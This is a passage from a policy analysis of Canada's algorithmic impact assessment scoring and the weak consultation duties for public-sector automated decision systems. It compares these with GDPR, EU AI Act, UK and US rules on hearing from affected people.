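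Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation. Four of them, worth 10 points, are about consultation. The other 37, worth 67 points, are about data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, including audit trails and the process for challenging a decision.

If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, its risk score is reduced by 15%. The score is then converted to a percentage of 169. A result up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

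To earn the full deduction, the department needs 80 per cent of the 77 points, or 62 if it scores in whole numbers. Consultation accounts for only 10 points, so the department can consult nobody and still earn the full deduction if it loses no more than five of the other 67.

Suppose a department is building a tool to screen benefit claims, and its raw risk score is 90. That is 53.3% of 169, which puts the tool at Level III. The team has kept audit trails, protected personal data and set up a way to challenge decisions, so it earns 62 mitigation points without speaking to any claimants. Those points bring a 15% deduction, which lowers the score to 76.5, or 45.3%, and moves the tool to Level II.

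Claimants lose several protections as a result. The software may refuse their claims without an official making the final decision. The deputy head no longer has to approve the tool, so approval falls to the assistant deputy minister who runs the programme and presumably wants the tool. The notice doesn't have to direct claimants to an explanation of how the tool works, and staff don't need the technical training. Claimants keep the expert review and still get reasons for a refusal.

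As in this example, the deduction moves any system with a raw score from 87 to 99 down from Level III to Level II. A system with a raw score from 129 to 149 falls from Level IV to Level III, so it needs one expert reviewer instead of two and no longer goes to the Treasury Board. A system with a raw score from 44 to 49 falls from Level II to Level I. The department then doesn't have to arrange any peer review, so no independent expert has to check the answers that produced the low score.

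There is a reasonable case for a deduction. It encourages departments to work carefully on privacy and data quality, and a well-managed system is likely to make fewer mistakes. However, the levels are supposed to measure how much a decision can affect someone, and losing a benefit hurts just as much when the department has kept excellent audit trails. The sharp cutoff at 80% is also hard to defend, because a department with 61 mitigation points gets no deduction while one with 62 gets the full 15%.

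A department with between 52 and 61 points from the other questions could pass the threshold by adding the points for consultation, which gives officials a reason to consult. Perversely, the people they consult could, by taking part, help to move the system down a level and lose their right to a human decision.

The Secretariat states that only a new assessment can change a project's level, and that putting the required safeguards in place does not. But every project needs a second assessment before launch, so a system that starts at Level III could be rated Level II once the team has enough mitigation measures to report, even if the risks are the same.

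Another instruction is for teams to pick the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't vouch for. On risk questions, though, a team that hasn't found out whether its system could harm a particular group gets a lower risk score than one that has looked and found a problem. The second assessment should correct some of these answers, as should a good reviewer if the system still scores high enough to need one.

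### What departments must do and what they may skip

Officials do not have to consult the people a system will affect, but they must involve the department's lawyers from the concept stage, before the department builds or buys anything. For systems at Level II or above, the department also needs the expert review and a Gender-based Analysis Plus, a study of how the system might affect different groups, taking account of factors such as sex, age, disability and race. An analyst can complete that study from existing data without meeting anyone in those groups.

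The directive does not require departments to consult clients, but the questionnaire includes four questions about consultation. They cover whom the department consulted, at what stage, whether those people raised concerns, and how the team will document and address what they said. A department that consulted nobody loses up to 10 points. One that did consult may have spoken mainly to other officials, since the Secretariat mentions federal colleagues, as well as clients and interest groups, when it tells teams to have their consultation approach ready.

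In the peer review guide, the Secretariat similarly recommends that departments include "stakeholders from impacted groups" in consultations on the review, "where possible". A researcher from an advocacy group could serve as the expert reviewer and bring knowledge of the people affected. But the researcher would be a proxy for them, would need a security clearance and would have to keep the review process confidential.

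Of the five features of standing, the directive does best on information. A published assessment and an expert's report are much more than Pittsburgh's residents had about predictive policing. But the assessment is a form for officials. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of the system that sorts visa applications from people overseas, found that only nine of the 65 risk questions in the published assessment asked for a long written explanation, so the form contained limited detail about how the immigration department used the system or whom it affected. An applicant could learn the system's score from the form but would struggle to work out how the software was likely to treat their own application.

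Notice before deployment is weak because the public version of the assessment can appear late and people have to look for it on a government data portal. Few visa applicants are likely to check the portal before they apply. Lawyers and advocacy groups might check it for them, which is probably the most realistic way for the assessment to reach affected people in time.

The directive doesn't create a forum where people can comment on a system, or oblige a department to answer objections from the public. The project lead does have to prepare a response to the expert reviewer's findings, but departments are only encouraged to publish that response. A claimant may therefore be able to read that an expert recommended changes without finding out whether the department made them.

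Officials and ministers can stop a system. The deputy head can refuse a Level III system, and the Treasury Board can refuse a Level IV system. Ministers answer to voters, so someone who depends on a benefit can vote against a government that automates it badly, but that gives them only very indirect control over one piece of software. Foreign visa applicants can't vote, though the directive covers them fully.

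The Secretariat recorded in its French-language report on the *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* that stakeholders had stressed the need for the public to take part in deliberations and decisions about AI. They also asked for a peer review framework, and departments now have a detailed guide to it. Public participation was not among the seven topics of the fourth review. The Secretariat did propose asking departments which stakeholders they had engaged and at what stage, and both questions are in the current questionnaire. This should improve the records of any consultation that happens, but it doesn't require departments to consult.

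This would be fairly easy to change, because departments already complete an assessment at the start of the design phase. The Secretariat could require them to publish it, take comments for a couple of months and respond to those comments in the final assessment. Some answers in the first assessment would be guesses, and a few projects would take longer. But people would see the plan while the department could still change it, and the final assessment would show whether the department had done so.

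## What the Canadian record shows

Nearly two years after the Treasury Board issued its directive, federal departments had published only one algorithmic impact assessment, the Treasury Board's own. Borthwick (2021), in *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, took this count from the Globe and Mail. The newspaper also revealed that the defence department had used two AI-based hiring services to recruit executives without assessing either. A spokesperson said AI had not made the final hiring decisions. That defence would be weak under the Treasury Board Secretariat's current guidance, which covers software that picks candidates for interview. The department had a better case in 2021, because the directive did not apply to internal services until 2023, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a study of legal controls on AI.

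Publication then picked up slightly. Researchers writing in The Conversation counted 18 assessments in spring 2024. That August, Kaye (2024) put the total at 22 in *AI Governance on the Ground*, with nearly half from the immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). Departments have since added at least four. The Open Government Portal lists one on facial recognition for passports, one on study permit extensions, and one on the border agency's Remote Reporting programme, which involves a smartphone app. The newest, GC HR and Pay's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), Compensation Virtual Assistant (CVA)* (2026), concerns software that helps handle public servants' pay cases. If departments have withdrawn none, the total is now at least 26.

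### Comparing the assessments with the AI Register

In November 2025 the government published its first AI Register, a public list of systems that federal institutions are exploring, building or using. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) gives the total as more than 400 systems in 42 institutions, and the register has exactly 409 entries. The two lists cover different things, so dividing 26 by 409 to get about 6% doesn't show that departments almost always ignore the directive.

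Many registered systems, such as tools for translation and legal research, don't need an assessment because they don't make or support decisions about people. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found that 86.3% of the systems were for government employees to use. They also found that 44% were still in development, so departments would not yet have to publish assessments for many of these.

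Treating the 86% as exempt would be just as wrong. Employees operate many of the systems that governments use on the public. For example, only employees use Fuzzy Search, a tool for border officers, but it affects travellers by flagging those who are high-risk. It draws on 28 banks of personal information.

Some assessed systems may also not belong in an AI register. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a written answer to an MP's question, lists seven published assessments and states that three of the systems do not use AI. Those three follow rules that staff wrote, but the directive still applies because they help to decide applications. Das and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a published assessment. That figure has a similar problem, because the 303 come from a list that researchers compiled to show where Canadian government agencies use AI, whether or not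 a tool needed an assessment.

### What the register leaves out

Das and colleagues used the register's complete dataset to study how departments describe their AI. They counted features such as who built each system and whether it used personal information, then coded the descriptions under three themes: the algorithm, the administrative procedures around it, and staff judgement. The first author did the initial coding, and the other three discussed and revised it. The team did not calculate agreement between separate coders, so the percentages are more reliable than the interpretations.

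Das and colleagues found that departments wrote a lot about technical capabilities and saving time but rarely explained how they trained staff or how officials were supposed to check a result. Many entries did not mention the possibility of error, and about 24% did not specify what data the system used. The researchers call these omissions "bureaucratic silences" and argue that the register presents AI as a reliable tool, which makes it harder for people to see that there is a decision they could contest.

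Das and colleagues also noticed few completed impact assessments among the register's entries, and suggested that this might indicate a gap in compliance. This is weak evidence, because the register was not set up to show compliance. The law professor Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, describes it as a rough first version and recommends adding links to the assessments. According to an OECD summary, officials assembled it from existing material, including assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. A missing detail may therefore mean only that those sources did not include it. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they could study only what departments had documented, and cannot judge how the systems work in practice.

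Between January and March 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asked the public how to improve the register, and it planned to report the responses that autumn, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. People could therefore comment on the list of systems, but not on whether the government should use any of them.

The most telling omission from the register is Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that immigration officers have used since 2018 to view applications in condensed form. Lawyers and advocates have complained that officers relied on the summaries and sent refusals with generic reasons. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook in the register under that name. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, says that Chinook does not use AI and does not make or recommend decisions.

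That may explain why Chinook isn't in an AI register, but under the current guidance the directive also covers tools that merely summarise an applicant's file. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, an undated list of the immigration department's tools, lists the assessment of a tool that puts application information into one spreadsheet as "in progress". The tool is evidently Chinook, which is old enough to be exempt, so the department may be assessing it voluntarily, though years after officers started using it.

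The same list is a fairer test of compliance than the register, at least for one department. The department has completed assessments for eight of the nine listed tools that automate part of a decision. The ninth, for electronic travel authorisations, is exempt because it predates the requirement, though it is one of the few that can approve an application without an officer. Another four tools assign applications to officers, and the department considers an assessment unnecessary for these because they don't recommend a decision. On paper, the department complies well for the tools it accepts are covered.

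### Publication before and after launch

For six of the immigration department's tools, public records give both an approximate launch date and the date when the department published the assessment.

| Tool | First use | Assessment published |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visas, overseas applicants | 2018 for the first countries; January 2022 for all | 21 January 2022 |
| Spouses and partners in Canada | Spring 2021 | 5 August 2021 |
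| Visitors extending a stay in Canada | October 2022 | 7 October 2022 |
| Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which looks for fraud patterns | 2023 | 28 December 2022 |
| International Experience Canada work permits | Late 2023 | 7 November 2023 |
| Spouses and partners overseas | May 2024 | 30 May 2024 |

The assessment of the fraud tool came out before the tool launched, while the assessment of the tool for couples in Canada came out at least six weeks after launch. The visa tool had been sorting real applications for over three years before anyone outside government could read an assessment of it, though as an older system it was exempt until the department changed it significantly.

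A late publication date doesn't prove that the department broke the rules. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the requirement to publish before launch began with the April 2023 amendments. Before then, the department could have completed the assessment for couples in Canada on time and published it later. Officials knew that timing was a problem, since the consultation draft of the *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed "Timing of AIA Release" among the challenges.

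The timing of the assessment for couples overseas is harder to excuse. By 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required departments to publish an assessment's final results before a system went into production. The department published too late unless it launched these tools on one of the last two days of May.

In its 2023 answer to the MP, the department reported that nobody had found it in breach of the directive. It also claimed a perfect score on the questions about the directive in the government's Management Accountability Framework, an internal review of how departments are run. Both claims may be accurate, and they predate the overseas launch. But under the rules that applied until April 2023, a department could comply fully and applicants could still learn about a tool only after the department had started using it on their files.

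### Whom the department consulted

IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers two tools used on work permit applications from people already in Canada, including recent graduates. The tools approve the eligibility of routine applications and sort the others by complexity. Officers make every final decision, and the tools can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. The assessment rated the project Level II, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat defines as moderate impact.

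In the questionnaire's section on consultation, the department ticked many internal groups, such as its lawyers, communications staff and IT security team. Outside the federal government, it listed academics, trade unions, other governments and immigration lawyers. It did not record when it spoke to them, what concerns they raised or what it changed as a result. The version of the questionnaire it used asked only which groups a department had engaged.

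Applicants are not on the list. Lawyers and academics may have made good points on their behalf, but they were proxies, and lawyers mostly meet applicants who can afford them. Recent graduates living in Canada should have been easier to reach than almost any other group the department deals with. The only trace of applicants' views is a remark that clients were unhappy about delays, which the department gave as a reason for automating.

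Applicants might well have welcomed faster decisions and still had questions about the sorting. Officers receive a spreadsheet showing how the tool sorted each application. The department trains them not to let the sorting influence their decisions, and checks whether officers would approve the same applications as the tools. That check can detect whether the tools approve applications too readily, but it would not reveal whether officers had become more suspicious of applications the tools did not approve, which those applicants would probably want to know.

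The published form would not help applicants much in finding this out. The department withheld the sorting rules to protect the integrity of the immigration system, and had not published its procedures for testing the data for bias. Yet it answered "No" when asked whether the algorithm would be a "(trade) secret", which added nothing to the risk score. The answer is defensible if the question is about commercial secrets, but applicants still can't see the rules.

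The department posted a notice on its website the day it launched the tools, too late for anyone to object beforehand. When it wrote the assessment, it was still planning to update the privacy notice on the application forms. The assessment, published in September 2023, describes the launch in the past tense, so the tools were apparently already running when the department finished writing it.

The assessment for overseas visitor visas is similar. *Is This Not Enough?*, the study of that system, reports that the department consulted academics, the Privacy Commissioner's office and immigration lawyers. The expert review dates from 2018, before the directive existed, and the assessment does not cover everything the directive requires, according to its page on the government's data portal.

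That review is unusual because it records both a recommendation and the department's response. The reviewers, from the National Research Council, suggested trying more complex models, including neural networks. The department kept its decision trees, which sort applications through a series of simple tests, because they were easier to explain. This was probably the better choice for applicants, although they had no say in it.

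After its third review of the directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat planned to add Indigenous groups, accessibility working groups and others to the questionnaire's list of stakeholders. It also promised to encourage departments to consult outside groups. With a longer list, officials may think of people they had forgotten, but they can still leave all the new boxes empty.

### How lawyers and applicants use what is published

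For Will Tao, an immigration and refugee lawyer in British Columbia, the assessments are the main public source on the software that sorts his clients' applications. The department released its Gender-based Analysis Plus, the study of effects on different groups, with the assessment for International Experience Canada, which lets young people from abroad work in the country. Tao, who has criticised the process, told Kaye that the release surprised him and called it "unheard of in terms of public disclosure". Lawyers had asked for such studies before, with little success.

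The document helped them discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the department categorises applicants. A lawyer can use that information to prepare an application or challenge a refusal. It is more useful than anything in the work permit assessment, which repeatedly mentions "rules" but doesn't state any. However, it mainly helps people deal with a system the department has already decided to use.

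In a brief to Parliament, the Bellissimo Law Group commended the department for modernising but asked for a law requiring impact assessments for all uses of AI, along with external consultation and outside audits with enforcement powers. Such a law would remove much of the department's freedom to decide which tools need an assessment.

Applicants without a lawyer have to guess how the process works. *Is This Not Enough?* examined 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. The researchers used software to group the posts by theme, then closely read the groups specific to visitor visas, which made up about 5% of the total. People asked how much money they needed to show and whether already having an American visa would speed things up. They compared waiting times to work out when they might get a decision. One pregnant woman wanted her parents there for the birth and feared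 that another refusal would count against them later.

The department had rated the visa tool's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the tool only approves applications. The assessment did not treat waiting as a harm, but the Reddit posts show that people can lose a job or a parent's help with a new baby because of a delay. The department would probably have learned this from a few conversations with applicants. The posts don't refute the rating, because the people who wrote them are not a representative sample and nothing in the posts shows that the tool made anyone wait longer. The tool may even have given officers more time for the other applications by approving the easy ones.

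Benoit Deshaies, a Treasury Board official who helped oversee the process, told Kaye that the quality of the assessments had improved over five years, though it still varied. IT departments had often run the early ones, and Deshaies thought that technical experts without a background in law or human rights might not be equipped for the job. A colleague, Dawn Hall, credited a wider mix of staff with improving the immigration department's work. Both were judging a programme they ran, but the fuller publications that Tao noticed support their view. However, a wider mix of staff can improve an assessment without consulting any applicants.

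### Evidence of no effect and missing evidence

The clearest result on the outcome scale is a change in documentation. The immigration department now publishes more expert reviews and studies of effects on different groups, and it promised in its 2026 briefing to continue. Lawyers had pressed for some of these changes, but the department does not credit them.

There is no documented case of the department redesigning, delaying or dropping an immigration tool because of an impact assessment. Its briefing for the minister and its answer to the MP do not mention one, and Kaye's account of the interviews with Treasury Board officials gives no example from any department.

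That does not show that the assessments had no effect, which would take a recorded objection and a system that stayed the same despite it. The National Research Council's advice on complex models comes close, but it was a technical suggestion from experts, made before the directive existed. There is no equivalent from applicants, because the department did not list them among the people it consulted. The lawyers and academics it did consult may have persuaded it to change something, or it may have ignored them.

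Assessments may also have influenced designs in ways that outsiders can't see. If a team removed a doubtful rule between its first assessment and its second, the public would see only the improved system, because departments don't have to publish the first.

One possible example is the department's policy that its tools may approve applicants but never refuse them. The department used this policy to justify several low ratings in its work permit assessment, so the questionnaire gives officials a reason to design tools this way. However, IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* describes the 2018 visa pilot as already picking out routine applications for faster processing. The general approach therefore predates the directive, and the department may have chosen it for legal or practical reasons.

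Answers to the current questionnaire could show whether a department launched a tool unchanged after applicants objected to it. The older assessments can't show whether this happened, mostly because the Secretariat did not ask departments what anyone had said.

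## Duties to seek people's views in European, British and American law

Canadian departments may launch a system without consulting anyone it affects. Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required many European organisations, at least on paper, to seek people's views on risky uses of personal data. American federal agencies had a similar duty for a few months in 2024 and 2025. Nearly all of these provisions are qualified, usually by "where appropriate", and the organisation that wants the system is the first to decide what is appropriate.

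| Provision | What it requires on hearing people | Main qualifiers | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35(9), also in UK law | Seek the views of people whose data the organisation will use, or of their representatives | "Where appropriate"; commercial, public and security interests | Since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Nothing, though the organisation must list the groups it is likely to affect | None needed | From 2 December 2027 |
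| EU AI Act, recital 96 | Nothing binding; organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups | "Where appropriate" | Explains Article 27 |
| White House memorandum, 2024 | Consult affected communities and invite public feedback | Feedback "where appropriate"; waivers | Practices due December 2024, replaced April 2025 |
| White House memorandum, 2025 | Seek feedback from end users and the public | Agency's judgement; waivers; exempt pilots | Practices due April 2026 |

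### What "where appropriate" allows

Under the GDPR, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Software that scores benefit claimants or screens visa applicants would normally need an assessment. Article 35(9) requires the organisation, as part of the assessment, to seek the views of "data subjects", the people whose data it will use, on the "intended processing". The word "intended" helps affected people because it means the organisation must consult them before the system is launched.

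The rest of the clause gives organisations a lot of discretion. Suppose a town wants to use software to pick out benefit claims for fraud checks. Officials could decide that consultation is inappropriate, because claimants who knew what the software looked for could avoid it, and the clause expressly protects public interests and the security of the processing. If they did consult, they could talk to a welfare charity and no claimants, because the clause allows them to consult representatives instead. They could then launch the software unchanged, because the clause only requires them to ask for views.

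European data protection regulators adopted guidelines in 2017 that close some of these gaps. An organisation should record its reasons if it decides not to seek people's views, or if it goes ahead against the views it received. This is close to a duty to respond, but the organisation doesn't have to publish its reasons, so the people who objected may never see them.

The clause also doesn't cover everyone affected. A program that sends patrols to particular streets may use no data about most residents, so they are not data subjects even though more police will be watching them. The EU has a separate data protection law for policing, in which the rule on impact assessments doesn't mention anyone's views.

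### How often organisations ask

The best recent evidence on practice comes from *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), an interview study with 26 practitioners. Eleven said that organisations rarely, if ever, involved data subjects. Five did involve them, including one who had to ask people for their views on healthcare products. The sample is too small to give a rate for Europe as a whole. But practitioners have some reason to overstate their own compliance, so actual practice is unlikely to be much better than they described.

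Another six practitioners treated the employee council as the data subjects. That makes sense for software that monitors staff, but a council elected by employees has no mandate to speak for customers or benefit claimants.

Some practitioners said they didn't involve people because an industry might have millions of data subjects. This is a weak excuse, since nobody has to ask all of them, and even a dozen of them in a meeting might notice something the project team had missed. Lack of staff is a more convincing reason. One practitioner said that in 99% of cases a single person has the data protection duties, and that person is unlikely to have the time or training to run a workshop.

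Nine practitioners said that outside companies carry out their own assessments, and one complained that these were sometimes too thin to accept. These companies are further removed from the people affected, since a vendor that sells the same product to many towns knows little about the claimants in any of them.

*Where are the Missing Data Subjects* (2024), a policy brief from the Brussels research group SMIT, concludes that organisations running smart-city projects need more specific guidance before Article 35(9) becomes meaningful. It recommends borrowing methods from technology assessment, an older field with more experience of public participation. *Data Protection, Control and Participation beyond Consent*, a book chapter on the same clause, finds that involving data subjects can bring benefits in some cases, which is a fair reason to qualify the duty. A hospital that replaces its payroll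 software probably doesn't need a citizens' panel. The problem is that the same qualifier, "where appropriate", also applies to systems that score people for fraud.

A standard form might help. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, consulted on a draft template for these assessments until 9 June 2026. According to *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, use of the draft is voluntary, but national regulators should later align their own templates with the final version. In Catalonia, DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* already has a heading for the "Opinion of data subjects", and leaving that section blank would be awkward to explain to an inspector.

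### Who enforces the GDPR duty

National regulators can fine an organisation up to €10 million, or 2% of its worldwide turnover if that is higher, for breaking the rules on impact assessments. They can also ban the processing. However, some EU countries exempt public authorities, which run many of these systems, from fines. Individuals can complain to the regulator or go to court.

Regulators and judges have acted against poor assessments. In 2024 the Greek data protection authority fined the migration ministry €175,000 over two surveillance systems in asylum seekers' camps, partly because the ministry's impact assessments were incomplete. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London applied the separate rules for policing and found fault with South Wales Police's assessment of live face recognition. By then the force had been scanning crowds for about three years.

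No regulator is widely known to have fined an organisation solely for failing to seek people's views. This isn't surprising, because outsiders can rarely read the assessment and so can't tell whether the organisation skipped this step. The organisation can also say it judged seeking views inappropriate, which is hard to disprove.

Regulators seldom see these files before launch either. An organisation must consult the regulator only if it concludes that a high risk will remain after its safeguards, and few organisations conclude this about their own projects. In the presentation *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024*, García Sánchez (2024), an official at the regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives the small number of such consultations as one reason for surveying those institutions again.

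### The AI Act's new assessment

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a second assessment, the fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires it of public bodies, and of private companies that provide public services, when they use a "high-risk" system. That category includes many tools for benefits, education, policing and migration. Systems that manage critical infrastructure are exempt. Banks that score borrowers and insurers that price life or health cover must also do the assessment, whoever owns them. An ordinary private company that uses AI to sort job applications doesn't have to.

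Before first using the system, the organisation must set out:

- how it will use the system in its own work
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- which specific harms those groups might suffer
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The third item covers more people than the GDPR does, because it includes anyone the system is likely to affect, whether or not the organisation holds their data. But an official could complete it by writing "housing benefit claimants", without meeting any claimants. The official can complete the fourth item, on harms, from the vendor's documents.

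The EU AI Act mentions stakeholder involvement only in recital 96, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act without creating obligations. According to the recital, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders" where "appropriate", including representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a stronger version of what became Article 27 of the EU AI Act. It would have required most organisations to involve representatives of affected people as far as possible, and to give bodies such as equality and consumer agencies six weeks to respond. The requirement was dropped during negotiations with national governments. This history makes it hard to argue in court that Article 27 contains an unwritten duty to consult.

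### The draft template

The EU's AI Office has to produce a questionnaire for these assessments. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, a notice of 16 November 2026, the draft turns Article 27(1) into guiding questions and follows its structure. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the draft. None of the six items in Article 27(1) covers consultation, so any question about whether affected people were consulted would have to draw on the recital. An organisation that had consulted nobody could say so and still comply with the Act.

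Such a question would still be useful. Canada's questionnaire shows that departments will at least name the groups they spoke to when a form has a field for them, and a regulator could compare the answers across hundreds of systems. Anyone who wants the final form to address this firmly can comment until 15 January 2027.

The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) urged the Commission to include meaningful public consultation in developing the template, and the Commission is now holding a consultation. The Commission also wants to test the draft on real systems, but its call for testers addresses the organisations that will fill in the form, and it seeks a balance of sectors, sizes and countries among them.

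Others have suggested fuller methods. *Proposing PaFRIA* sets out a participatory version of the assessment for organisations covered by the Act. Mantelero's (2026) advice note for EU-funded researchers, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, includes a section on participation. The note carries a disclaimer that it is not official guidance and cannot create new obligations, so local authorities can ignore it.

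In similar cases, organisations may also rely on a previous assessment, including one that the system's provider carried out. *Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment for high risk AI systems*, a copy of the article that appears to include amendments from 2026, also lets them refer to or paste in parts of their data protection assessment. This avoids duplicate paperwork, and it could help affected people if the earlier assessment recorded a proper consultation. Article 35(9) of the GDPR still applies where a system uses personal data, so the town with the fraud software would have to ask claimants for their views or decide that asking was inappropriate.

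Once the assessment is complete, the organisation must send the results to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The European Commission's *Article 27* shows that this is a notification, so the organisation doesn't have to wait for approval. Public authorities must also put a summary of the results in an EU database before they use the system, though the public cannot see the entries for policing, migration and border control. A public summary would give campaigners some notice, but the Act doesn't give them a set period to comment.

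Enforcement looks weak as well. The Act as adopted sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of listed duties, but Article 27 isn't on the list, which leaves penalties to national law. Nobody has enforced the article yet, because it doesn't apply until 2 December 2027. Legislators postponed it from 2 August 2026 in a package of changes known as the Digital Omnibus. If a public authority starts scoring people before the article applies, it will do the assessment after the launch, if at all.

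### What a British committee wants

Britain kept Article 35(9) when it left the EU, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act. The government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models in the King's Speech of July 2024 but has yet to introduce a bill. *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Open Rights Group, puts the current number of public AI contracts at about 1,500, worth a reported £3.35 billion.

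English courts can quash a public body's decision if the body consulted people unfairly, for instance by asking for their views only after it had made up its mind. But public bodies have no general duty to consult. An authority that consults carelessly on a new AI system therefore takes a legal risk it might have avoided by not consulting at all.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, wants much tougher rules. It published its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), on 14 September after receiving more than 70 written submissions and holding ten hearings. The report makes 20 formal recommendations, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The most relevant one here is that AI systems with a high risk of harming human rights should need approval before anyone supplies or uses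 them. Developers and users would also have to investigate and prevent serious risks, in proportion to their role and the gravity of the harm.

Nobody in Britain can currently approve or refuse an AI system before its release. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a summary of the committee's report, explains that regulators can't test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones. Computer Weekly reported that these regulators include Ofcom, which regulates communications, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. Committee member Baroness Chakrabarti compared the gap to having no medicines regulator.

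Requiring approval in advance would give the regulator the power to stop a system from being used, a power that Article 27 lacks. But the committee's summary doesn't include a duty for the regulator to hear affected people before deciding on a particular system. For example, the committee learned of AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The regulator could approve or reject such a tool without hearing from any prisoners, even though they are easy to find.

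The summary proposes a public consultation on which uses of AI to ban. The candidates include subliminal techniques and the misuse of biometric data, and Rijo adds software that infers people's emotions. Such a consultation could give people more influence than a hearing on one product, because a ban would settle the question before any agency had spent money. It would do little for someone who objects to how a permitted system works.

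The committee also wants organisations to state when they use AI that significantly affects people, and to explain what they use it for. As in Canada, though, they could give that notice on the day the system launches.

The government had two months to reply. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December, complains that the 14 November deadline had passed without a response. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also records no commitments. The closest the government has come to stating a position is a letter of 23 September to a different committee, in which the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". For now the recommendations are not binding, and Article 35(9) remains the main British rule on seeking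 views about a system that uses personal data.

### Two White House memoranda

The strongest wording came from the United States and lasted four months. In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-10 on federal agencies' use of AI. It set minimum practices for "rights-impacting" systems, roughly those that weigh heavily in decisions about matters such as benefits, housing, policing or immigration. Before using one, an agency had to test it, assess its impact, and consult affected communities, including underserved ones. It also had to invite public feedback where appropriate.

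Under the memorandum, agencies had to use the feedback they received in their decisions about the system. If an agency concluded from the feedback that a system would do more harm than good, it was not supposed to use the system. Neither Article 35(9) nor Article 27 connects people's views to the decision in this way, although the agency still weighed the harm against the good itself.

The budget office also anticipated the fraud problem, which the GDPR leaves each organisation to solve. It suggested that agencies talk to a representative group when consulting the people under investigation was impractical. A benefits agency could have discussed a fraud score with a panel of claimants without revealing whom it suspected.

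Agencies had wide latitude in choosing among the acceptable methods, however. They could hold public meetings or publish requests for comment, but they could also use usability tests or customer surveys after a transaction. A usability test can show whether people understand a web page, but it is unlikely to reveal that they object to the agency scoring them at all. A survey after a transaction on a live system comes too late to give people a say before deployment.

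Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt these practices, and they could ask for up to a year more. In April 2025 the budget office, now under President Trump, replaced the memorandum with M-25-21. The duty to consult therefore never took effect for systems whose extensions ran past that change.

The new memorandum covers "high-impact" AI and keeps several of the old practices, including testing and an impact assessment before use. It still includes a practice on feedback, now from "end users and the public", but drops the specific duty to consult affected communities. This matters because the end user of a fraud score is often the caseworker who reads it, so an agency could collect plenty of feedback without consulting any claimants.

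Waivers work similarly under both policies. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after deciding in writing that following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report waivers to the budget office. Affected people have no part in the decision. The 2025 policy also gives chief AI officers the job of promoting AI use in their agencies, which is in tension with deciding when to waive safeguards.

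The 2025 memorandum also lets these officers exempt pilot programs that are limited in scale and length, as long as the agency tracks them and, where practicable, lets people choose whether to take part. An exemption for small trials is reasonable when participants have volunteered, but if they haven't, the first people a system is used on may have less protection than those it is used on later.

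Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place for high-impact systems, and they are supposed to stop using any system that doesn't comply. The budget office oversees compliance. Neither memorandum gave affected people a right to sue over a missing consultation, though they may sometimes have a claim under the separate law on federal rulemaking. There is no well-known case of an agency switching off a system because the agency had failed to consult people about it.

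Both memoranda also apply only to federal agencies, while state agencies run many of the programmes that poorer Americans depend on. In a 2024 survey cited by the Federation of American Scientists, 59% of state and local government employees said their agency had already made an AI application available. The Federation finds that only a few states have set up a process for deciding on certain AI systems. In other states, people whose food assistance depends on state software may have no say before it is launched unless the agency chooses to offer one.

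## Consultation run by the agency that wants the system

An agency that offers people a say voluntarily also decides when to hold the meetings, whom to invite and what to write down. It usually works in this order:

1. It asks for bids and signs a contract with a company or a university team.
2. The team designs the system.
3. The agency presents the work at meetings.
4. Ethicists or other experts review the design.
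5. The agency launches the system.

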